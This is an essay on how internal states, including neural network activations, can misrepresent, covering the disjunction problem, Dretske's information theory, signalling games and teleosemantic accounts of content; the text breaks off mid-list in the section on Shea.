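# Misrepresentation, Norms of Accuracy, and What AI Systems Represent

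## What it means for an internal state to represent, and to be wrong

In the philosophy of mind and in cognitive science, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides what a system does because it stands for that thing. Beliefs, perceptions and memories are familiar examples, and many researchers now describe the internal states of artificial neural networks in the same way. Philosophers often hold that a state represents the world only if it could get the world wrong. They disagree about what makes a state wrong and whether being wrong requires some kind of norm. The answers affect what researchers can justifiably claim to have found inside a network.

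Suppose someone looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow in the field for a horse. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for people who study the insides of neural networks, uses this old example. Philosophers use the word "vehicle" for the thing in the person's brain that represents the scene, presumably a pattern of neural activity. The vehicle's content is that there is a horse in the field. This content has a correctness condition, which states how things must be for the representation to be accurate. In this case, there must be a horse in the field. There is only a cow, so the condition fails and the person misrepresents the scene.

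The same neural pattern also tracks something, meaning that it varies reliably with some condition in the world and so carries information about it. But it occurs both when there are horses in daylight and when there are cows in the dark, so an observer who knew only these regularities could just as well take it to stand for "horse or cow at night", in which case nobody has made a mistake. This is the disjunction problem. For there to be a mistake, something has to tie the pattern to horses alone. One candidate is an accuracy norm, a standard by which the pattern is supposed to be accurate and has failed if it is not. Such a norm goes further than a correctness condition, which states only what it would take for the pattern to be accurate.

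### Three claims about error

Discussions of such cases tend to slide from error to norms, and from norms to truth, without marking the steps. There are three claims here, and each needs its own defence:

(a) Whatever can represent can misrepresent.

(b) Misrepresentation requires a norm.

(c) The norm must be one of accuracy, not of usefulness.

Claim (a) has the widest support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that philosophers often regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation, and it explains why with an example. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on the others, so a state that could not be false would not have that content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which applies the idea to neural networks, likewise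 lists the possibility of misrepresenting a thing among the conditions for representing it.

The argument is good, but it concerns only the possibility of error. A state that has never been wrong can still satisfy claim (a) if it would be wrong in some circumstances. The belief that seven and five make twelve is an awkward case, because it cannot be false and yet seems to represent something. A defender can answer that the person who holds it could have formed a false belief about the sum, but this moves the capacity for error from the single belief to the system that produces such beliefs. The encyclopedia entry applies its point only to representational states "of most kinds".

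Claim (b) is often accepted along with claim (a). In the dialogue about interpretability, a speaker identified only as Steve presents the philosophers' case. He holds that an account of representation must explain how one group of atoms can be wrong about something, and he treats this as the same problem as accounting for normativity. They may be the same problem, but that needs an argument. Someone could agree that the horse-state has a content and that the field does not match it, but hold that error is nothing more than this mismatch. On that view, a mistaken perception is like a map that puts a river in the wrong place. We can find the difference by comparing the map with the land, without asking what the map ought to have shown.

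Claim (c) is stronger still, because a norm might exist and have nothing to do with truth. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists think about representation, gives the case of an animal with an internal state whose content is that a predator is nearby. Fleeing from a harmless shadow does the animal little harm, while failing to flee from a predator may kill it, so the animal may do better if the state errs systematically towards false alarms. If, to use invented numbers, being caught is a hundred times as bad as a needless flight, and flight always works, then the animal does better to flee whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a hundred. Most of a well-tuned animal's alarms could then be false, so its alarm state would often fail by the measure of accuracy while succeeding by the measure of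 usefulness. Anyone who says that such a state misrepresents has chosen accuracy as the measure, and claim (c) is that this choice is forced.

One can therefore accept only (a), or accept both (a) and (b) and hold that the norm is a practical one. The claims differ in what someone who studies a network has to show. For (a), they must show that a state has a content that the facts could fail to match. For (b), they must also show that a standard applies to the network's states and explain where it came from. For (c), a standard of good performance would not be enough.

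### Two senses of "norm"

Much of the disagreement over claim (b) is about what "norm" means. In one sense, a norm is a standard against which things can be measured. For example, a plank either is or isn't two metres long, but it has no duty to be. In the other sense, a norm is a requirement that a person or thing ought to meet, such as the requirement to keep one's promises. Gilaitis, in *On Some Objections to the Normativity of Meaning*, finds both senses in the work of the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who accepts that meaning is normative in that it pertains to a standard, but denies that it is prescriptive, that is, that it tells anyone what to do.

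The dispute is best known from the philosophy of language, where it has a compact form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) sets out what it calls the simple argument, which begins from a principle that nobody in the debate denies:

- If "green" means green for a speaker, then it is correct for the speaker to apply "green" to an object if and only if the object is green.

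From this the argument moves directly to a prescription:

- If "green" means green for a speaker, then the speaker ought to apply "green" to an object if and only if the object is green.

Opponents say the step is invalid because "correct" in the first principle only divides applications of the word into two kinds, such as the true and the false, and this does not entail that anyone ought to do anything. Defenders reply that correctness is normative by nature. Gilaitis adds that pointing to a non-normative use of "correct" does not settle which use matters for meaning. He also objects that the opponents pick the wrong sort of mistake. Someone who misremembers and says there is beer in the fridge has the facts wrong but is not mistaken about what "beer" means.

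That last distinction limits how much of the debate carries over to internal states. Taking a cow for a horse is a mistake about the facts, like the one about the beer, so a norm for the proper use of words would not explain it. But the gap between the two principles is the same. That a horse-state is accurate only when a horse is present does not yet imply that it ought to occur only then. Another reason to be wary of adding the "ought" is the principle that "ought" implies "can". Many philosophers hold this principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity calls initially plausible though controversial. On a dark enough night, no visual system could tell the cow from a horse. If error were the breach of a requirement, and nothing could be required beyond one's abilities, then the person at the window would have made no error, but that person is still wrong about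 the animal.

A bare standard, however, is too easy to find. One can measure the horse-state against the presence of horses, the presence of cows or the phase of the moon, and it will sometimes fail each of them. A theory of error needs a standard that belongs to the state, so that falling short of it counts as a failure of that state. Biological functions offer a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin although it cannot secrete any. Saying that the gland malfunctions does not imply an "ought". Teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content and error from functions fixed by selection or learning, relies on descriptive norms of this kind. The "supposed to" in the definition of an accuracy norm can be read the same way, as a standard that belongs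 to the state and implies no duty.

The system also does not have to know about the standard or try to follow it. *Norms of Intentionality* defends norms that are part of what gives a state its content but do not guide the thinker by motivating compliance. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) treats being answerable for misusing a concept as a substantive extra condition on having it, and leaves it to those who invoke the condition to establish it.

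### Inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a calculation done in layers. The network first converts the input, such as an image or text, into a list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies some simple further operations and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The intermediate lists are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights are fixed once training ends. Because an activation is a list of numbers, researchers often picture it as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and speak of directions in that space.

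Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from a target. For a language model, the target is the word that came next in some text, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. A probability of one half yields a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred yields about 4.6. A training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this a very large number of times. The usual loss scores only the output and doesn't specify what the activations in middle layers should represent, yet those activations become organized. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how, in networks that classify images, early layers may come to function as edge detectors, while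 later ones become sensitive to parts of objects.

Researchers look for such order with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property of the input from the activations. To look for part of speech, they run many sentences through a language model, record the activation at each word, label each word as a noun or verb, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. The rule is usually linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds up the results, and classifies the word as a verb if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the rule also works on sentences that weren't used to fit it, the activations carry information about part of speech in a form that is easy to read. Baker and colleagues stress that this kind of decoding cannot show whether the system itself uses the information.

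To find that out, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations while the network runs and observing how the output changes. They may blank out part of an activation (ablation), replace it with the activation from a run on another input (patching), or push it along a chosen direction (steering). If pushing the activation towards the "verb" side makes the model continue the sentence as though the word were a verb, then the later layers, which are the downstream system here, respond to the difference the probe found. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has turned this combination of probing and intervening into explicit criteria for representation.

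### Two uses of "representation"

Machine-learning researchers commonly call any intermediate activation a "representation". Baker and colleagues describe a permissive use of the word, on which any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. Landau and Keren defend this usage for engineering purposes because it lets people build, compare and compress internal encodings without first settling what the encodings are about.

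The philosophical use of "representation" is stricter. The state must have a content, and the content must matter to what the system does with the state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains the distinction using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A system can have high mutual information with a feature of its environment and still have no state that represents that feature, because no state plays the corresponding part in its processing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that even people who use the word loosely call activations representations because they assume the activations encode something the system can use.

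Explaining mistakes requires the stricter notion of representation. Suppose a language model receives the words "The two runs", where "two" makes it clear that "runs" is a noun, and gives high probability to "quickly" as the next word and almost none to "were". A researcher finds at "runs" the kind of activation that normally accompanies verbs, and concludes that the model mistook a noun for a verb. In the loose sense, the activation represents the input, as every activation does, and there is nothing wrong with it, because it is exactly what the weights produce from those three words. The researcher's explanation requires the activation to represent something false, that "runs" is a verb, and the later layers to have responded accordingly. A description of the arithmetic alone could account for every step from input to output, but it would not explain why the output, though bad for this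 sentence, would have suited a sentence with a verb in that place.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a parallel case, in which a hypothetical network approximately carries out a simple procedure. One step of the procedure registers whether two things are the same. The network gives the wrong label for some pair of inputs. On this account, it is natural to say that the relevant part of the network misrepresents the two inputs as the same, and that this helps to explain the wrong label.

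### Vehicle and content in an image classifier

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" sometimes for a part of the network and sometimes for a property of the picture, which can make it unclear which of the two a finding is about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows this with quotations from well-known papers. In one sentence, features "are connected by weights", and a few pages away the word refers to dogs' heads. The essay proposes distinguishing the vehicle (the part of the network) from the content (what it represents), as Williams and colleagues also do.

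Suppose a network sorts photographs, and a certain direction in one layer's activation space stands for the presence of a dog's head. The vehicle is the activation along that direction, a numerical value inside the network that an experimenter can raise or lower. The content is that there is a dog's head in the picture. An experimenter can't tell from the number alone that the activation has this content. If the activation is high for a photograph of a mop, any error lies in the relation between the content and what is in the photograph, not in the number itself.

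Locating the vehicle and determining its content are thus separate tasks, and a researcher can do one without the other. An experimenter might prove that this direction is the one that drives the label "dog" and still not know whether it stands for dogs' heads or, in the essay's version of the worry about such models, just for things that look fluffy. The network has misrepresented the mop if the content is a dog's head, but has represented it correctly if the content is something fluffy, and the activation is the same either way.

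## Why a state that only tracks something cannot be wrong

Measuring what an activation tracks is a problematic way to decide what it represents. By this method, an activation that varies more closely with dogs' heads than with fluffy things perhaps stands for dogs' heads. Philosophers applied the same idea to minds long before anyone applied it to networks. The problem is that whenever a state seems to make mistakes, it tracks some other condition better and makes no mistakes about that one.

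### Horses, cows and bits

Suppose a person sees 500 horses and 500 cows, and 50 of the cows appear at night. One of the person's visual states becomes active for every horse and for the 50 cows seen at night, but not for the 450 cows seen by day.

| | Horse | Cow by day | Cow at night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State fires | 500 | 0 | 50 | 550 |
| State silent | 0 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

To find the mutual information between this state and a condition, one starts from entropy, H(X), which is the average uncertainty about X in bits. To calculate the entropy, one multiplies the probability p of each possible value of X by −log₂ p and adds up the results. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between X and Y is the drop in this uncertainty on learning Y:

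I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

Let X be whether the animal is a horse, and Y whether the state fires. Half the animals are horses, so the uncertainty H(X) is one bit. If the state does not fire, the animal is certainly a cow. If it fires, the animal is a horse in 500 cases out of 550, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. The state fires for 55% of the animals, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits. The state therefore carries about 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 bits of information about whether the animal is a horse.

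Now let X be whether the animal fits the description "horse or cow at night". 550 animals in 1,000 do, so X has an entropy of 0.99 bits. Knowing whether the state fires removes all of that uncertainty, so the state carries 0.99 bits about X. By this measure, "horse or cow at night" is a better candidate for the state's content than "horse", and if it is the content, the state has never been wrong.

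Other numbers would lead to the same result. The mutual information between a condition and a state can't exceed the state's entropy, which is 0.99 bits here, and a condition that obtains exactly when the state fires always reaches that limit. So anyone who chooses contents by the highest mutual information will always have a candidate on which the state is never wrong. A condition that obtains exactly when the state is silent also reaches the limit, because one can predict the firing from it equally well. Mutual information is therefore unsuited to choosing contents, since it measures how much one can learn about a question from the state but doesn't fix which answer the state stands for.

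### Dretske's definition of informational content

The philosopher Fred Dretske knew about this gap when he wrote *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), an influential attempt to build mental content out of information. In his own summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he observes that one can average how much information several messages carry but not what they are about. There is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He therefore defined the content of a single signal. Leaving out a clause about what the receiver already knows, the definition is:

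- A signal carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F, given the signal, is 1, and without the signal it is less than 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes it certain that there is some, so no signal can carry false information. Dretske accepted this, and said that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

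When the visual state fires, the probability that there is a horse is 500/550, or about 0.91. So by Dretske's definition, the state doesn't carry the information that there is a horse, even when the person is looking at a horse in full sunlight. It does carry the information that there is either a horse or, at night, a cow, which is true every time the state fires.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, stated the difficulty in general form. Suppose that S usually causes a state R, but T sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that R represents S and is in error when T causes it. But if a state represents whatever it correlates with best, then R represents "S or T", because it correlates better with that than with S alone, and R is correct even when T causes it. As Fodor remarks, a correlation can be more or less reliable, but there is no such thing as a miscorrelation. This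 disjunction problem also arises when nobody has made an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who thinks of dogs because of a question about what kind of animal is called Fido. The person has no false belief, but a theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs rather than "dogs or questions".

Dretske's channel conditions don't by themselves explain how a state could misrepresent a cow at night as a horse. Channel conditions are the things that must stay fixed for an instrument to carry information. For example, a voltmeter is reliable only as long as its spring doesn't weaken. Dretske sets the probability of these conditions failing at zero. If daylight is a channel condition for seeing animals, the calculation leaves out the cows at night, and the state carries the information that there is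 a horse. But the calculation then covers only daylight, when the state makes no mistakes. At night the channel condition fails, and we have no reason yet to think that the state still stands for a horse.

Fodor makes a similar point with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. The diameter tracks either one when the other stays fixed. He sees no grounds for saying that the coin represents one and that the other is a background condition. With a thermometer, we can choose only because its function is to measure air temperature, and the correlations alone do not establish that function.

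### Fixing the content during learning

Dretske explained error through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and gives some kind of feedback, until a structure in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. The structure keeps this content after the lessons. If the child then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has fired without the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief. We can treat the horse-state the same way. If all the lessons take place by day, the state fires for horses and never for cows, and so carries the information that there is a horse. After the lessons, the first cow seen at night triggers the state and causes a mistake.

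Fodor objects that the proposal makes the difference between truth and falsehood depend on the moment when a learner stops acquiring a concept and starts using it in earnest, and that there is no such moment. He adds that the proposal cannot account for errors in innate representations, which are not learned. Neither objection seems fatal, since many useful distinctions have vague boundaries and innate representations might need a separate theory.

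His main objection, which is more serious, is that the lessons did not tie the state to horses alone. If a cow had appeared at night during the lessons, the state would have fired for it, since by hypothesis it fires for such cows afterwards. No such cow appeared, so "horse" and "horse or cow at night" covered the same animals during the lessons, and the state tracked both perfectly.

Dretske can't say that only what actually happened in the lessons counts, because in his theory informational content depends on lawful relations, not coincidences. His thermometer carries no information about a room in someone else's house that happens to be equally warm, since it would have read the same if that room had been colder. He also let unrealised possibilities widen a concept's content. Fodor cites his treatment of an imaginary planet where some of the "water" is H₂O and some is a different substance,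 XYZ. On Dretske's view, a person there who learned the concept only from XYZ still has the concept "H₂O or XYZ". If samples the learner never met can widen that concept, cows at night can widen the concept of a horse.

Dretske's method for excluding unwanted contents has the same weakness. All water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns to recognise water always receives information about oxygen too. To show that the child's concept is still *water*, Dretske suggests presenting other things that contain oxygen, such as rust and air, to which the child won't respond. This test relies on cases outside the training samples. But the aeroplane is also outside them, and the child does respond to it, so the same test supports "bird or aeroplane".

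Fodor considers one more reply on Dretske's behalf, that the teacher would have corrected the child for calling a cow at night a horse, but not for calling a horse a horse. This distinguishes the two contents, but it makes what the state represents depend on the teacher's intentions. Intentions are themselves representations, which a theory of this kind was supposed to explain. Fodor's later answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory, does not involve a teacher.

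### Lowering the required probability

Few natural signals make anything certain, so one could require a probability lower than 1. If 0.9 were enough, the horse-state would carry the information that there is a horse, and when it fired for a cow, that content would be false. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch (2014) agrees that this would remove the problem of error, at least in its acute form, but he thinks its drawbacks outweigh this benefit.

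Dretske had already described the problems with setting the threshold for carrying information below 1. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91), but not the information that s is both, because the joint probability might be lower than 0.9. Information can also be lost along a chain of two signals that each have a reliability of 0.91, because the reliability from end to end may be only about 0.83. There is also no principled place to set the threshold, although the horse-state has the content "horse" at 0.9 and lacks it at 0.95.

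A threshold also gives the state more contents than we want. "Horse or cow at night" still qualifies, with a probability of 1, so when the state fires for a cow, it has one false content and one true one. The probabilities give us no reason to judge the state by the false one. And in some species most alarm calls are false alarms, as Skyrms and Barrett (2019) note in *Propositional content in signals*. With any threshold above one half, those calls would not have the content that a predator is near.

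A more cautious version drops the threshold and says that a state carries information about horses if it changes the probability that a horse is there. The horse-state raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.91. This is a realistic account of how signals work, and it allows for false alarms. But when the state fires for a cow at night, that is one of the 50 firings in 550 that happen without a horse, and the 0.91 already counts those. Such firings still make a horse more likely. No single firing is false unless we add a rule that turns the raised probability into a claim that a horse is there.

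This doesn't show that every theory built from probabilities and causes must choose the disjunction. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined 8 basic theories of this kind and 240 hybrids, and found that some can handle the disjunction problem. Others can handle the distality problem, which is to explain why a state represents the horse and not something closer along the causal path, such as the pattern of light at the eye. They found that none of the theories can handle both problems.

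### Content in a signalling game

Another group of philosophers began with communication. In 1969 David Lewis described a model called a signalling game, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Skyrms and Barrett give the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. He then brings an umbrella or leaves it at home, and both benefit if he makes the right choice. Brian Skyrms developed the model in *Signals* (2010), where, as Birch explains, natural selection or trial-and-error learning replaces rational choice, so senders and receivers don't need to understand anything. Birch suggests that mental representation might be a form of signalling inside the head, so the horse-state can serve as an example here too, with early vision as the sender and the rest of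 the brain as the receiver.

Skyrms defines the informational content of a signal by how it changes the probability of each state of the world. For each state, one divides its probability given the signal by its probability without the signal, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and −∞ if it rules the state out. The signal's informational content is the full list of results. Birch illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and four possible states: an eagle nearby, a leopard, a snake, or none of these. One call might have the content ⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩. If the four states were equally likely beforehand, this call raises the probability of an eagle from 0.25 to 0.5 and that of a leopard to 0.3, and lowers each of the others to 0.1.

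Skyrms turns this list into something that could be true or false by joining with "or" all the possibilities that the signal does not rule out. The monkey's call rules out nothing, so it has no substantive content. For the horse-state, the list is ⟨0.86, −∞, 0.86⟩ for horse, cow by day and cow at night, respectively. The state rules out a cow by day and multiplies each of the other two probabilities by about 1.8. Its content is therefore "horse or cow at night", the same disjunction as before.

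Birch shows that no content of this kind can be false. For a signal to have a false content, two things would have to be the case:

- The signal rules out some state of the world.
- On at least one occasion, a sender uses the signal when that state obtains.

Skyrms identifies the probabilities with frequencies in the population, so a signal rules out a state only if senders never use it in that state. A false signal would have to be sent in a state it rules out, so no signal can be false.

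This is a serious gap, because biologists regularly describe animal signals as false. Skyrms and Barrett discuss female *Photuris* fireflies, which imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. If the content of the flash were just the information it carries, it would be something like "receptive female or hungry predator", so the predator's flash would be true.

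### Content from a nearby equilibrium

Birch's repair is to take a signal's content from the information it *would* carry under better conditions. The signal has the content it would have at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour. A separating equilibrium is a stable pattern of behaviour in which each state of the world has its own signal, and senders use that signal only in that state. A signal's content can then rule out a state in which senders actually use the signal, because behaviour at the equilibrium determines what the content rules out. Birch prefers this to an appeal to functions partly because a deceptive sender may be working exactly as it should.

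He applies the proposal to the Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith named after an Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, was dying when he gave his water to another wounded soldier. A sender is needy or healthy and may signal for water, and a relative, the donor, decides whether to give it any. Suppose the sender is equally likely to be needy or healthy. In this example, which uses made-up values, water adds 0.9 to a needy sender's fitness and 0.5 to a healthy sender's. Giving water lowers the donor's fitness by 0.4, and signalling lowers the sender's by 0.1. The two are siblings, so each counts the other's gains and losses at half their value.

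If only needy animals signalled and donors always responded, a healthy animal would benefit from signalling too. It would gain 0.5 from the water, minus 0.2 for its sibling's loss, and lose only 0.1 by signalling. The animals can instead settle into a mixture in which needy senders always signal, healthy ones signal a third of the time, and donors respond to a third of the signals. Neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour. A healthy sender expects to gain a third of 0.3 from signalling, which equals the 0.1 it loses by doing so. Three quarters of the signals come from needy animals, so a donor that gives water provides an average benefit of 0.8. The donor counts this as 0.4, which equals what it loses by giving the water.

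On Skyrms's account, the content of this signal is ⟨0.58, −1⟩, because it raises the probability of need from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the probability of health from 0.5 to 0.25. It rules out neither state, so it isn't false when a healthy animal sends it. But if signalling cost 0.3 instead of 0.1, healthy animals would no longer gain from it, and in the resulting separating equilibrium only needy animals would signal, so the signal would rule out health. On Birch's account, the signal therefore means that the sender is needy even when signalling costs 0.1, and a quarter of the signals are false.

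Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest separating equilibrium can give a signal the wrong content. They describe a game with three states and three signals in which the sender always uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3, it uses signal 3 in 99% of cases and signal 2 in the rest. The smallest change that would give each state its own signal is to move signal 2 to state 2. Signal 2 would then mean state 2, although the sender has never used it there. They propose instead that signals get their content from situations in which sender and receiver have common interests. On this view, the *Photinus* flash gets its content from encounters between males and receptive females, so the predator's imitation is false.

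This works well for deception but less well for honest mistakes. Early vision and the rest of the brain presumably have the same interests at night as by day, so considering only cases of common interest does not exclude the cow in the dark. Skyrms and Barrett allow for infrequent mistakes by taking the content from a perfect equilibrium that actual usage approximates. But whether usage is perfect or only close to perfect depends on how one divides up the states of the world.

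Birch calls this the partition problem and says he has no solution. Vervets sometimes give the leopard call for a cheetah. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, the call is false, but if "large feline predator" is a single state, it is true. The same problem arises for the horse-state. If the states are "horse" and "cow", the nearest separating equilibrium is one in which the visual state fires only for horses, so firing for a cow at night is an error. If the states are "horse or cow at night" and "cow by day", the system is already at a separating equilibrium and makes no errors. Birch mentions the option of counting two states as one when they have identical payoffs in all circumstances. A cow at night and a horse would then be different states if mistaking one for the other ever made a difference to the animal. He worries that payoffs in nature depend on such fine details of the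 environment that few real populations would be anywhere near a separating equilibrium.

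## Standards of correctness that come from selection and learning

Birch's account left open whether a horse and a cow at night count as one state of the world or two, and present correlations don't settle this. Teleosemanticists instead hold that what a state represents depends on which past effects of such states explain why the system still has them.

The idea rests on the etiological theory of functions, which most teleosemanticists accept. On this theory, the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping kept animals alive and so explains why animals have hearts today. The heart also regularly makes a thumping sound, but that is not its function because the sound did not help animals survive. In the philosopher Karen Neander's version, a part has the function of doing whatever earlier parts of its type did that added to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural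 selection to favour the genes for it. How often the part succeeds makes no difference, so the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg even though hardly any do. Functions can lapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories gives the example of a penguin's flippers, which descend from limbs used for flight but no longer have that function. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection.

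To get from functions to errors, philosophers nearly always use a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a simplified form, the reasoning is:

1. Ancestral frogs had a visual mechanism that went into a certain state when an insect flew past, and this state triggered the tongue.
2. Often enough, the frog ate the insect. Frogs with the mechanism left more offspring, which is why frogs have it today.
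3. The mechanism therefore has the function of producing the state when there is an insect within reach.
4. Someone flicks a pellet past a frog today. The state occurs without an insect, so the mechanism has not done what it is for, and the state is false.

Misrepresentation is only one reason such a function can go unfulfilled. If the frog detects an insect but its tongue misses, the frog goes hungry even though its visual state was correct.

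The same reasoning applies to learning, and it improves on Dretske's earlier treatment of the horse-state. In that theory, a cow at night counted against the content "horse" simply because it would have triggered the state during the lessons. If content depends on what explains the state's survival, a merely possible trigger does not count against "horse". The child kept the state because responding to horses had good results, and a cow that never appeared does not help explain the state's survival.

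Teleosemanticists disagree mostly about the word "insect" in the third step. "Food" or "small, dark, moving thing" would also fit the story, and the choice determines whether the frog was wrong about the pellet.

### Dretske and the magnetic bacterium

Dretske turned to functions in "Misrepresentation" (1986). He kept his strict notion of carrying information, which he now called indicating, and proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle doesn't indicate how much petrol is in the tank, but it still has the function of doing so.

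For an example without a designer, he considered marine bacteria that cannot survive in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that pull them towards magnetic north. Where these bacteria live, this also takes them downwards, into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards into water with more oxygen, which kills them.

Dretske saw that whether this is a natural mistake depends on how one describes the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have misrepresented the water above. But if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have indicated it correctly, because the bar magnet has changed that direction. Natural selection favoured the magnets for doing both, since they indicated where there was little oxygen by indicating the direction of the field. Adding another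 sense wouldn't settle which description is right. If the bacterium also detected light, its state could have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", and the bar magnet would make that disjunction true.

Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new cues to the same thing, there is no fixed list of cues that its state could be about instead, so the state has to be about the thing itself. The bacterium can't learn new cues, so its state has no determinate content and it makes no definite mistake. The same is presumably true of a frog whose snapping is innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, philosophers dispute whether the requirement works. It also seems too strict, because it would rule out errors in any innate form of perception.

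In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, but he kept it for the kind of content that explains what an animal does. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) illustrates the idea with an animal that sees a light whenever there is a peanut on its right. The animal reaches to the right, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to reach that way when the light comes on. It was rewarded because the light indicated a peanut, so its new internal state represents a peanut on the right. If the light later comes on without a peanut, the state is false. This standard depends on the animal's own history rather than on what its ancestors did.

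### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan explains content by starting from the system that uses a representation. In "Biosemantics" (1989) and other works, she treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, her term for this downstream system. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer, whose function is to provide food. The state's content is whatever the state had to correspond to, on past occasions, for such consumers to succeed in the way that helped them spread. That success required food within reach. On this account, the state therefore represents food at a certain place and time, and the frog is in error whenever it snaps at something inedible.

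Similarly, swimming along the magnetic field helped the bacterium's ancestors only because it took them away from oxygen. The lecture notes *PHL471*, which discuss "Biosemantics", therefore say that the magnets represent the direction away from oxygen, not the direction of north. When the bacterium follows a bar magnet upwards, it misrepresents where the oxygen is, even though its own magnets work properly.

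Millikan does not require that the state ever guaranteed food, only that past matches were frequent enough for frogs to benefit from them. This fits species in which most alarm calls are false. Her account also suggests an answer to Birch's difficulty about the vervets' leopard call. In his chapter *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau notes that vervets run into trees when they hear this call, and he takes the call to be true when that response would be appropriate to their survival. Field biologists could investigate whether trees protect vervets from leopards and cheetahs equally well, and did so in the past. If so, a call given for a cheetah may be true.

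Millikan also holds that representations come in systems. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose direction and duration vary with the nectar's location. Two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. A single rule relates dances to places, so even a dance no bee has performed before has content and can be false.

### Neander: what the producer responds to

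Neander begins with the system that produces the representation. On her account, a sensory system has the function of responding to something if that thing causes it to enter a certain state and natural selection favoured the system for being disposed to respond in this way. That state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet with those features makes no error.

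On Neander's account, frogs can still be wrong. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Its state is false because the hand and limbs are not small, dark and moving in the right way.

Light reflected from the speck also causes the state, so Neander needs a reason to exclude the light from the content. She adds a second condition:

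- If natural selection favoured the system for responding both to a distant thing and to something nearer along the causal path, the state represents the distant thing, provided that responding to the nearer one was a means of responding to the distant one and not the reverse.

The frog responds to specks by responding to patterns of light, and not the other way round. Some critics question whether this condition is consistent with her basic idea.

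Neander's definition gives a less clear result for the bacterium. A lack of oxygen doesn't turn the magnets, so it can't be part of the content. The Earth's field does turn them, but it acts through the field immediately around the bacterium, so it is the more distant cause. If natural selection favoured responding to the surrounding field as a means of responding to the Earth's, the bar magnet causes an error about the Earth's field, not about oxygen. If the content concerns only the surrounding field, there is no error unless the magnets are defective. Neander may not have to choose between these contents. Egan explains in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that the theory covers only low-level, non-conceptual cognition, and a bacterium may have no cognition at all.

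### Shea: a task that history has stabilised

Brain signals run forwards, backwards and sideways, so it can be hard to find a part that qualifies as the consumer. Shea therefore starts from what the whole system achieves. In his theory, an outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in varied circumstances.
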